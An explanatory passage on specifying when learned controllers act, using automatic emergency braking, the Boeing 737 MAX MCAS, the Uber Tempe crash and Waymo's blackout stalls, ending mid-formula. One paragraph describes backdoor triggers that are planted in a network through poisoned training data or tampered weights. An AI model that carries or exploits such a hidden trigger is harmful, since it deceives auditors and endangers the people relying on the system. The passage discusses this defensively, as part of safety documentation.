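# Documenting when learned controllers act in safety-critical systems

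## What is a trigger, and what changes when it is learned?

Cars, aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices contain automatic systems that can hurt people by acting at the wrong time or failing to act when they should. The controller is the part of such a system that turns measurements into commands to brakes, control surfaces, valves or other actuators. Its trigger is the condition under which it takes a given consequential action. Engineers have traditionally written triggers as rules in a program. They can also create a learned controller by fitting all or part of it to data, or by letting it learn by trial and error. A learned controller still has a trigger, but nobody wrote it. Its operator still has to state when it will act and explain afterwards why it acted on a particular day.

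Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a good running example because the action is simple and the function is common. A car with AEB measures the road ahead with a camera, radar or both, warns the driver of a likely collision, and brakes if the driver does not respond. In May 2024 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted a standard that requires AEB on all new light vehicles. That November, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified some of the standard's requirements in response to petitions.

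### A written trigger in numbers

The simplest written trigger for AEB uses time to collision. *UN Regulation No. 152* (UNECE, 2020, since amended), which sets approval rules for AEB in cars and vans, defines this as the distance to the target divided by the relative speed. Suppose the controller brakes whenever time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. A car 20 m behind a stationary vehicle and closing at 10 m/s (36 km/h) has a time to collision of 20 / 10 = 2.0 seconds, so the controller does nothing. Half a second later, at the same speed, the gap is 15 m and time to collision is 1.5 seconds, so the controller brakes as soon as the gap shrinks any further.

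The regulation requires a braking demand of at least 5 m/s². At that rate a car slows by 10 m/s in 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m, so the car in this example stops about 5 m short of the vehicle ahead if the brakes respond at once. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the same rule triggers braking at 30 m, but the car needs 40 m to stop and hits the vehicle ahead at 10 m/s. The same trigger can therefore prevent a collision at one speed but only make it less severe at another.

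The 1.5-second figure is an illustration. UNECE's 2020 text requires braking once the system has detected "the possibility of an imminent collision", and limits the impact speed in set conditions. On a dry road, a passenger car approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h must not touch it, while one approaching at 60 km/h may still hit it at up to 35 km/h. The manufacturer chooses a trigger that meets these limits, and the driver may never learn what it is. Kia's *Emergency Braking*, a page of an owner's manual, lists speed ranges for braking against oncoming traffic and states that the target must enter the function's "operating area". It does not give a threshold, which is the value a measurement or score must pass for the action to follow.

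An activation is one occasion on which the controller takes the action. A false activation is one that the situation did not call for. A missed activation occurs when the situation called for braking and the controller did not brake. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, describes the American standard's two tests for false activations. In one, the car drives towards a flat steel plate of the kind used to cover trenches. In the other, it passes between two vehicles that stand outside its path. Regulators are still considering the problem, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper of September 2025 on false activation among the documents for further amendments.

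Nobody can count either kind of error without first deciding when the action is needed, which is not always obvious. For *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context*, analysts reviewed video of more than 2,000 collision warnings from two modern vehicles in ordinary driving. They judged a crash possible and imminent in nine. The others were not all errors, since a warning has to come early enough for a driver to react. The false-warning rate for these cars is over 99 per cent if only those nine warnings count as needed, but far lower if the definition also includes justified early warnings.

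### The activation set

A formal definition helps here, mostly because it forces one to list everything the action depends on. Let *x* be the controller's inputs at one moment, and let *m* be its memory: whatever it carries over from earlier moments, including its settings and operating mode. The controller is a function π that maps each pair (*x*, *m*) to an action, and also updates *m* for the next moment. The activation set for braking is then

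A = { (*x*, *m*) : π(*x*, *m*) = brake }

that is, every combination of input and memory for which the controller brakes. The bare time-to-collision rule has no memory, and its only inputs are distance *d* and closing speed *v*. Its activation set is all pairs with *v* > 0 and *d* / *v* < 1.5. On a graph with closing speed along the bottom and distance up the side, this is the area under the line *d* = 1.5*v*. The point (10 m/s, 20 m) lies above the line and (10 m/s, 14 m) lies below it.

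Practical controllers are rarely this simple. To keep one bad radar reading from stopping the car, a designer can add persistence, a requirement that the condition hold for a set time. If the rule needs three consecutive readings below 1.5 seconds, a reading of 14 m at 10 m/s leads to braking only if the previous two readings also qualified. Hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for starting and stopping, has a similar effect. If braking starts below 1.5 seconds and ends above 2.0, a car at 1.8 seconds brakes only if it was already braking. In both examples the same current input can lead to different actions, so the current input alone is not enough to describe the trigger correctly.

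Whether and when a car warns or brakes also depends on its mode and on the driver's actions and settings. UNECE lets manufacturers give the driver a way to switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB), provided that this takes at least two deliberate actions and that AEB comes back on at the next ignition. A driver can also interrupt the braking, for example by flooring the accelerator or operating the indicator. Kia's *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist warning message and brake control* describes a menu with early, normal and late settings for the first warning, so two identical cars in identical traffic can warn at different times.

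All of these parts can be inspected in the AEB module of Autoware, an open-source software package for self-driving vehicles. According to its documentation, *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, the module stays inactive when the vehicle is not in its autonomous state or is moving at less than 0.1 m/s. When the module works from raw sensor points, its behavior also depends on earlier measurements, because it keeps a queue of recent estimates of the obstacle's speed, discards the expired ones and uses the median of the rest.

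### Four places where learning can enter

Designers can replace different parts of this arrangement with learned components, and which part they replace determines how much of the activation set an engineer can still work out from the design.

Often the learned part is perception. A trained network turns camera images into a list of objects with distances and speeds, and a written rule uses that list to decide when to act. The rule is as readable as before, but it now applies to estimated distance and speed, and the design does not show which images produce a given estimate. If the true gap is 20 m and the network estimates 14 m, the controller brakes at a true time to collision of 2.0 seconds while still following its written rule. The network's choice of category can matter as much as its distance estimates. According to Hyundai's *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist operation*, the collision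 warning works at speeds up to about 111 mph for a vehicle ahead but only up to about 49 mph for a pedestrian or cyclist. At 60 mph, then, whether the warning is available depends on how the system classifies the object.

A designer can go further and have the network output a score, for example a number between 0 and 1 for the danger of the scene, with a written instruction to brake above 0.9. Readers can then see the threshold and any persistence requirement. They also know that raising the threshold to 0.95, with nothing else changed, can only remove cases from the activation set, though they can't tell from the design which ones. The score has no unit, unlike a limit of 1.5 seconds, which anyone can check with a stopwatch. A score of 0.9 need not correspond to a 90 per cent chance of anything, so someone has to justify the choice of threshold from data.

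A policy learned end to end turns sensor data directly into driving commands, and it may contain no threshold. Braking comes in degrees, so someone has to decide what counts as an "activation", such as any demand above 5 m/s². An engineer can read the format of the inputs, the range of the outputs and the training method. *openpilot 0.11*, a release note for comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, describes training the driving policy inside a "world model", a second learned network that predicts the next camera frame from earlier frames and a steering or acceleration command. Knowing this helps explain how the policy came about, but it does not give the distance at which the car will start to slow for a stopped lorry.

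The last arrangement puts a supervisor around the learned controller: a simpler, separately verified component that overrides it when a written condition holds. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes one on the device that connects openpilot to the car. A stored variable, `controls_allowed`, determines whether control messages may reach the car's internal network. Turning on cruise control sets it, and pressing the brake pedal must always clear it immediately. Other supervisors act on their own account, as Autoware's AEB module does when the rest of the software has failed to detect an obstacle in time. In terms of sets, let P be the cases in which the supervisor lets a braking command through and F the cases in which it brakes regardless. The activation set of the whole system is then

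(A ∩ P) ∪ F

where A is the activation set of the learned controller alone. The supervisor's design fixes P and F. An engineer can therefore be sure that the system brakes everywhere in F and nowhere outside P and F together, provided that the supervisor's own measurements are right. Between those limits the answer depends on A, which remains as obscure as it was. How much safety such limits can buy depends on how tightly someone can draw them.

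A single vehicle can combine these arrangements. For example, learned perception can feed a learned policy, which is overseen by a supervisor whose inputs come partly from a learned detector. It is best to document each part separately, since a label such as "rule-based" may be true only of the last step.

### Why code documents a trigger and weights do not

Source code is not always easy reading. Autoware's module brakes when the obstacle is nearer than a safe distance, and for a stationary obstacle the formula for that distance is

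*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) + offset

where *v* is the vehicle's speed, *t* its response time and *a* its assumed deceleration. With the default values of 1 second, 3 m/s² and 2 m, a vehicle at 10 m/s gets 10 + 16.7 + 2 = 28.7 m. It looks as though the car in the earlier example, 20 m from the obstacle, would brake at once. However, the module checks only obstacles that lie on the vehicle's predicted path, and by default the prediction runs no more than 1.5 seconds ahead, which at a steady 10 m/s is 15 m of road. The obstacle at 20 m is not on it yet. For stationary obstacles the default settings thus amount to something close to a time-to-collision limit of 1.5 seconds, although the formula gives no hint of this. Someone who copied only the formula into a safety document would have misdescribed the trigger.

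Still, careful reading was enough to find that out, because the quantities have names and units, each inequality covers an unlimited number of cases, and the interaction between two parameters can be worked out by arithmetic.

Reading a trained network reveals much less about its trigger. The network's weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts. Together with the code that runs them, they fully determine the action for any input and memory, but they don't provide a compact statement of which inputs and memories lead to braking. Usually no single weight stands for "pedestrian" or "1.5 seconds", and many weights contribute to each decision. Engineers cannot try every case. A grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take 256 to the power of 1,000,000 different values, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Engineers have to sample the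 possible cases or analyse the network mathematically, and someone must then write down what they find about the trigger.

Changes to a written rule are also easier to review than changes to a network. If a developer edits the rule from 1.5 to 1.8, a reviewer sees one altered line and knows that braking will start earlier at every closing speed. Retraining a network may change nearly every weight, and comparing the old and new files does not show whether the car now brakes earlier, later or for different things.

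itemis, a software company, puts the matter more strongly in its glossary: machine-learning functions have no specification in the classical sense, because their behaviour comes from training data and not from a requirements document. This is right about where the behaviour comes from, but it goes too far if a reader takes it to mean that nobody *can* specify a learned function. A manufacturer can perfectly well write that the car must brake for a pedestrian in its path at 30 km/h. What it loses is the old assurance that programmers built the controller from that sentence. The training data cannot supply this assurance either, since two networks can agree on every example in the data and disagree about the next scene they meet.

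### Other things called triggers

Three neighbouring uses of the word cause confusion, because all of them can turn up in the same incident file.

The first comes from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise in road vehicles without any fault in the electronics. ISO (2022) defines a "triggering condition" as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. In its example, an AEB system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the misidentification, perhaps the angle of the sign or the light on it. The trigger, as defined above, is the controller's own condition for braking, for instance a time to collision below 1.5 seconds with whatever the system has identified as a vehicle. A triggering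 condition can also be present when the trigger is never met, as when low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera and the car fails to brake.

A recording trigger is the condition that makes a recorder save data. For event data recorders in American cars, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines an "event" as an occurrence that reaches the "trigger threshold" or deploys a restraint that cannot be reset, such as an airbag. An unofficial copy that CustomsMobile had checked in June 2026 has the same wording. The threshold is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. In that time, braking at 5 m/s² changes a car's speed by 2.7 km/h, and braking at 10 m/s² changes it by 5.4 km/h. So an emergency stop that avoids the crash does not count as an event, and neither does a false activation on an empty road. A manufacturer may set its recorders to save more. The controller's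 trigger is still a separate condition from the recorder's, so a document has to give both.

In computer security, a trigger is the pattern that sets off a backdoor. An attacker tampers with the training data or the weights so that the network behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears, such as a particular sticker on a sign, and then does what the attacker wants. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities fall under a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a team that works only from ISO 21448 is not instructed to look for backdoors. A hidden trigger is an activation condition that is present in a trained model but absent from its documentation. An attacker can plant one as a backdoor, or training can create one by accident, and an auditor may find either kind very hard to rule out.

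## What has gone wrong when a trigger was undocumented or misdescribed?

Documentation of a trigger can fail even when the trigger isn't learned and no one attacks the system. Engineers wrote the rule that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, yet neither the regulator's specialists nor the pilots had an adequate account of it. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 applied a written braking rule to perception software whose output kept changing. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut triggered a cautious rule in many of Waymo's driverless taxis at about the same time.

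### Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment two revisions behind

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, is a function in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control computer that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. After two crashes, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, asked a panel to review how the FAA had certified the flight controls. The panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), had members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, and published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

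MCAS moved the stabiliser when the flaps were up and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was too high for the aircraft's speed. It took the angle of attack from one sensor and did not check it against the aircraft's other one. After a reset it could act again, so a persistent false reading could produce repeated nose-down commands. FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first and second among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft. The trigger depended on memory as well as on current inputs, so a description of a single activation left part of it out.

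Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, MCAS took data from only one angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty. Mechanics had installed that sensor before the previous flight, on which the aircraft showed similar problems. The defect entry after that flight was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, and preliminary reports showed that MCAS had activated on both flights.

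During development, Boeing had widened the condition that triggered MCAS. It first added the function to give the aircraft acceptable handling in tight turns at high speed. In Revision C of the software requirements, the table that governed MCAS had only high-speed values, as on the military tanker version of the Boeing 767. During flight tests, Boeing found the aircraft's behaviour near a stall unacceptable and added low-speed values, which became Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update its system safety assessment beyond Revision C, and JATR saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software for later revisions.

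Boeing did not revise the assessment when it extended the function to low speeds, because it regarded high speed as the critical regime. But the change altered the function's purpose as well as its range, and both accident aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, a phase that an analysis limited to high speed was unlikely to cover. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, asked in his covering letter whether poor communication had helped to hide the change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

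Boeing also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would re-trim the aircraft after each. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move 1.08 degrees in the four seconds Boeing allowed for the pilots to respond. Without correction, two such activations would move it about 2.2 degrees, and three would move it more than 3. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. JATR found no studies to support that guidance, and cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

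A separate Boeing analysis covered combinations of failures. For angle of attack, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor had failed and the other gave a wrong value. Analysts had already classed this case as catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when Boeing added MCAS. A wrong value from one sensor while the other still worked seemed less severe, and they did not evaluate it separately, although MCAS had made it much more dangerous.

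The panel found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS". Boeing had briefed some FAA staff, but the description of the function was scattered over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and these went to groups that were not in contact with each other. The certification plans never described the extension of MCAS to low speed. Pilots had even less information, because MCAS was removed from the draft of their operating manual during certification. The removal also left the FAA board responsible for assessing pilot training without complete information about the function.

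JATR's members recommended, among other things, that the FAA reject descriptions of a function that are split among several documents. They wanted a new hazard assessment for each new function, covering both changed and unchanged parts. The rules for modified aircraft had focused the review on the change and the areas it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review even though they affected MCAS. The members proposed adding "areas affecting a change" to the process. They also asked for a documented procedure for deciding what goes into each pilot manual.

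Some of this may have been a failure of design rather than documentation. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and describing it fully in the manual would not have changed that. In November 2018 the FAA ordered Boeing 737 MAX operators to add procedures for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, but the second crash happened four months later. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators blamed both design errors and missing information, among several factors.

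The stronger argument for documentation is that it could have exposed the weaknesses of MCAS before the aircraft carried passengers. The panel believed that FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have demanded a special analysis, and that this would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface with which pilots raise the nose. Nobody can test that judgement, but the weaknesses are easy to see once the trigger is described on one page. Boeing later described the corrected version in one sentence, saying that MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to an erroneous angle of attack, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the control column.

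### Tempe: a braking rule that depended on a changing label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 carrying Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB published their analysis in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

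Uber had written down when the car should brake hard. Its rule defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking above 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. If braking within both limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked up to the limits. Otherwise, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The design did not include full braking merely to soften an impact, so the activation set for hard braking excluded collisions the system judged unavoidable.

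Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. Accepting some missed activations to avoid false ones may be defensible when an alert person sits behind the wheel, but the system did not warn the operator when the one-second suppression began.

The rule could not apply until the system predicted that something would be in the car's path. The recorded data show that this prediction depended on how the system classified the object.

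| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
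| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert; gradual slowing planned |

Each time the system changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which appeared to be standing still or travelling along the next lane. The system could predict a path across the road for an object consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

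So perception determined when the written rule fired, although nobody had changed the rule. The investigators described automated driving in general as relying on machine learning, and learned perception is known to produce unstable labels. The system also discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, which was an ordinary design choice. A reader would have needed to know about both the unstable labels and the discarded history to predict that the car would track a woman for 4.4 seconds before treating her as an emergency.

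Whether the car could stop in time depended heavily on when it began braking. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 m away and travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20 m/s. Stopping in that distance takes 20² / (2 × 74) = 2.7 m/s², which is moderate braking and well inside Uber's limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and had about 22 m left, based on the recorded speeds. It needed 27 m to stop at Uber's limit of 7 m/s². Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in roughly 21 m if the brakes had responded at once. That leaves almost no margin, so harder braking at that moment might not have saved her. Still, Uber's own limit seems to be a large part of why the collision counted as unavoidable.

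The limit on how quickly braking could increase made matters worse. If braking can increase by only 5 m/s² each second, it takes 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s². The car was already slowing slightly for a planned turn, but it still could not have reached the maximum permitted braking until about the time of impact. As with the two parameters in Autoware's braking module, a reader who looks at each limit separately would miss how they interact.

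The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and AEB might have helped, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. In the notation used earlier for supervisors, engaging Uber's software emptied F, the set of cases in which a separate component brakes regardless of the controller's output.

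Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its AEB avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB also reported that the function could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at just under 44 mph when the simulated braking began. The result suggests that switching off the factory system removed a useful safeguard, but it is less reliable as a prediction of what the system would have done that night.

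The written rule was clear, and the investigators found that the operator understood how the system worked. But she lacked information at the time, because the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. No regulator required a description of the system. Arizona did not require an application for testing with a person in the car, and the federal government's safety self-assessment was voluntary. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, although its cars had covered the route about 50,000 times and operators reported encountering people who crossed away from crosswalks.

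The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the trigger, as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

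The investigators therefore asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. They asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. None of the recommendations explicitly calls for a statement of when the car will brake, although a regulator that evaluated the assessments properly would have reason to ask for one.

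Uber changed the trigger after the crash. It removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, raised the limit on the rate of change of deceleration to 20 m/s³, kept an object's history when its label changed, and left the Volvo's own AEB on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber made several changes together, so the simulation cannot show how much each contributed. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms without the suppression, but only at speeds up to 25 mph, which is little evidence of whether false alarms would have been a problem at 45 mph.

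### San Francisco: many cars asking at once

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. The evidence about what happened inside the system is Waymo's own explanation, quoted in the press, and it deserves less weight than an investigator's findings.

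Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car may "occasionally" ask a person at a remote site to confirm its choice. This gives the request's frequency and purpose, but not the condition that triggers it. Someone who knew only about the four-way stops would have understood most crossings, but not the ones that caused trouble. A passage of Waymo's statement reproduced by Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, adds that the outage produced a concentrated spike in requests, then a backlog, and in some cases delays in answering. The company also said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but this is a count of successes and does not give a failure rate.

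Under this cautious rule, a single car waits briefly while a person looks at the scene, and then it proceeds. In a fleet, the wait can be much longer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 500 cars each meet 10 dark signals an hour and request help at one in 20. That makes 500 × 10 / 20 = 250 requests an hour. If each takes a minute, three people can answer 180 an hour, and the queue grows by 70 an hour. After two hours, 140 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 140 / 180 of an hour, or about 47 minutes. With only 300 cars, there would be 150 requests an hour, and the same three people would keep up.

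The two calculations differ in the length of the queue, although the car applies the same condition to the same kind of scene in both. Queue length determines how long the car will block the junction, but it is not among the car's inputs or memory. A test with a single car would pass every time. A test that treats requests as independent of each other will also miss the problem, because a power cut makes many cars send requests for the same reason within the same few hours.

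Stopped cars can then cause more stops. The Stanford CIS commentary noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first. That is hard if remote staff treat each vehicle as a separate case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also affected mobile networks. Network problems can also leave a request unanswered, though Waymo's quoted explanation was the backlog.

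Waymo's own planners seem to have been among those who lacked the information. According to IoT Insider, the company said that the outage had exposed limits in operational processes dating from its early deployment. A confirmation rule designed for a small fleet had stayed in use as the fleet grew, along with the number of requests that could arrive at once. As the blackout continued, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo was then updating the whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. That amounts to a new input to the trigger, so any existing description of the trigger would need to be revised.

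Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should go further and demand some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. This is reasonable because an earthquake could combine dark traffic signals and failed networks with damaged roads and a greater need to keep streets clear for ambulances. An update tailored to power cuts might not cover all of these conditions.

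### Sorting the failures

These cases contain four different documentation failures, and each calls for a different kind of check.

| Failure | Clearest example | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The document omits the condition | The pilots' manual did not cover MCAS | Compare the manual with the software requirements |
| The condition changes and the record does not | The MCAS safety assessment stayed at Revision C | Compare the version assessed with the version in service |
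| The condition depends on an upstream component that the description leaves out | Uber's braking rule depended on changing labels and discarded history | Trace each input back to its sensors and vary it |
| Nobody has tested the condition at scale | Waymo's cars sent more requests than staff could answer promptly | Simulate the whole fleet together with its shared staff and networks |

One system can have several of these problems at once. MCAS was missing from the pilots' manual, had expanded beyond what its safety assessment covered, and depended on a sensor that the review of changes did not include. Fixing the manual alone would have left the other two problems.

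Some of these checks also take much more work than others. A clerk with both files could have noticed that the safety assessment covered Revision C while the aircraft flew with Revision E. To find the problem in Uber's software, someone had to devise and run a test of what happens to a braking decision when an object's label changes several times in three seconds.

Machine learning makes two of the failures harder to catch. Retraining a perception network can change when a car brakes without changing the written rule or its revision number. An upstream sensor usually has a data sheet that lists how it can fail, but a trained classifier's tendency to switch between "vehicle" and "bicycle" isn't documented until someone measures it.

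## What should the specification of a trigger contain?

A trigger specification is the controlled document that states when a controller must act, what it does when it acts, and when it must not act. "Controlled" means that every version has a number and a date, and that nobody can change it without approval. Chemical plants, nuclear power stations and electricity grids have relied on such documents for decades, because their automatic protection can also do harm if it acts at the wrong time. Most of their requirements also apply to learned controllers, although the rules were written before such controllers existed.

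### What three industries write down

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic protective functions in process plants, such as closing a valve when pressure rises too far. It requires a safety requirements specification that covers the hazard, the safe state the function must bring about, the measurements, the values at which it trips, and the time it has to respond. The specification also covers resets, bypasses, how often the function is expected to be needed, and the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips (false activations).

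Engineers often summarise the logic in a cause-and-effect table. This one has invented values:

| Cause | Close feed valve | Stop feed pump | Open vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure above 18 bar | X | X | |
| Pressure above 21 bar | X | X | X |
| Temperature above 140 °C | X | | |

A reviewer can also see from the empty cells that overheating alone will not open the vent, and can ask whether it should. The table has no natural place for persistence or memory, so those go in notes beside it.

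American nuclear rules also distinguish between a limit and a setting. The federal regulation *Technical specifications* (eCFR) defines a reactor's safety limit as a bound on a process variable that protects a physical barrier against the release of radioactivity. The operator must set the automatic protection so that it corrects the problem before the variable passes that limit. In an example from the nuclear regulator, the NRC, a safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), which becomes the limit in the specifications. Suppose, with invented figures, that pressure can rise by 20 psi a second and that the protection needs three seconds to stop the rise. The setting can then be no higher than 1,325 − 60 = 1,265 psig, less an allowance for error in the gauge. For emergency braking, the limit corresponds to contact with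 the pedestrian, and the setting to the moment when braking starts. A specification should give both and explain the gap between them.

The operator must also state the lowest equipment performance at which the reactor may run, and the tests and calibrations that will confirm the equipment meets it. If equipment falls below that level, the operator must shut the reactor down or take a remedy that the specifications allow. The application summarises the reasons for the specifications, but the reasons do not become part of the binding text. One reactor's specification for its protective system, held by the NRC, follows this pattern closely, with an objective, trip settings, permitted bypasses and a "basis". Once the NRC approves the specifications, they are attached to the operating licence. If a licence has no designated specifications, the entire safety analysis report counts as the specification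 under the regulation, so operators have a good reason to write a shorter one.

Grid operators use remedial action schemes, which detect set conditions on the network and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator. NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023), a reliability standard for North American grids, requires the owner to submit a prescribed set of information for review before putting a new or "functionally modified" scheme into service or retiring an existing one. The reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid over a wide area, does the review. A draft, NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2015), explains that giving the coordinator this role reduces conflicts of interest, because the owner and the planners may do business with each other. The draft also includes a checklist to keep reviews consistent.

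The wording "functionally modified" suits learned controllers because it covers retraining that leaves the written rule unchanged. Including retirement also makes sense, because a protective function can be taken out of service, as happened in Tempe when Uber's software switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

### A field list

The requirements above, together with the failures at Boeing, Uber and Waymo, suggest thirteen fields.

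| Field | What the author states |
|---|---|
| Purpose and hazard | The harm that the action should prevent, and the harm that it can cause |
| Signals | Each input with its unit and source, and what happens if it is missing |
| Condition | The logic that joins the signals, or the regions described below |
| Persistence and reset | How long the condition must hold, what ends the action, and whether it can repeat |
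| Inhibiting conditions | Modes, settings and faults that prevent the action |
| Action and its limits | What the controller commands, how strongly, how quickly and for how long |
| Priority | Which function prevails when two command the same actuator |
| Human override | How a person can stop the action, and what the system tells that person |
| Expected activation rate | Activations per kilometre, hour or year, with the assumptions behind the figure |
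| Tolerated errors | The highest acceptable rates of false and missed activations |
| Versions | Software, model weights and threshold settings |
| Evidence | The analyses and tests that support the other entries |
| Approver and change history | Who accepted each version, when, and what changed |

The reset is easy to neglect. For MCAS, an entry reading "can act again after each reset, with no limit on the total movement" would have been hard to overlook. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes a research tool for deriving safety controllers from hazard analysis, in which the description of each hazard includes how operation resumes. In one example, a robot arm and a worker share a workbench. The controller uses a light barrier and the robot's position to detect when the worker reaches in while the robot is handling a piece. It then stops the robot and signals the worker to leave, and the robot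 resumes only after the worker has done so. If the arm hits someone, the controller shuts down the whole cell and calls for help.

Specifying priority can also take more than ranking functions. In Gleirscher's model, responding to the hazard at the workbench prevents the controller from responding to two others, a person close to the welding spot and a person inside the safeguarded area. An author who wrote a separate page for each hazard could miss this, so the priority field should name the other specifications that the trigger affects.

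Operators can compare the expected activation rate with how often the controller actually acts. In Gleirscher's model, a worker who is not permitted to enter the cell is assumed to decide to enter anyway 20 per cent of the time. If that decision arises 50 times a shift (an invented figure), the controller should detect about ten entries. If it records 40, either the assumption about people is wrong or the controller is acting without cause. For Waymo's requests to remote staff, the corresponding field would have needed two rates, one for an ordinary day and one for a city-wide power cut.

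### Regions for a learned trigger

For a learned controller, the author cannot fill in the "condition" field with the kind of readable rule an engineer at a chemical plant would write. But the author can still divide situations into a must-act region, a must-not-act region, and an undecided band where acting and not acting are both acceptable.

These regions contain situations in the world, such as a person two metres from the kerb, whereas the activation set A contains the controller's inputs and memory. The specification has to connect the two. Let *s* be a situation at one moment and O(*s*) the set of all pairs (*x*, *m*) of inputs and memory that it can produce, since the same pedestrian gives different images in different light. With M for the must-act region and N for the must-not-act region, the controller meets the specification if

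*s* ∈ M implies O(*s*) ⊆ A, and

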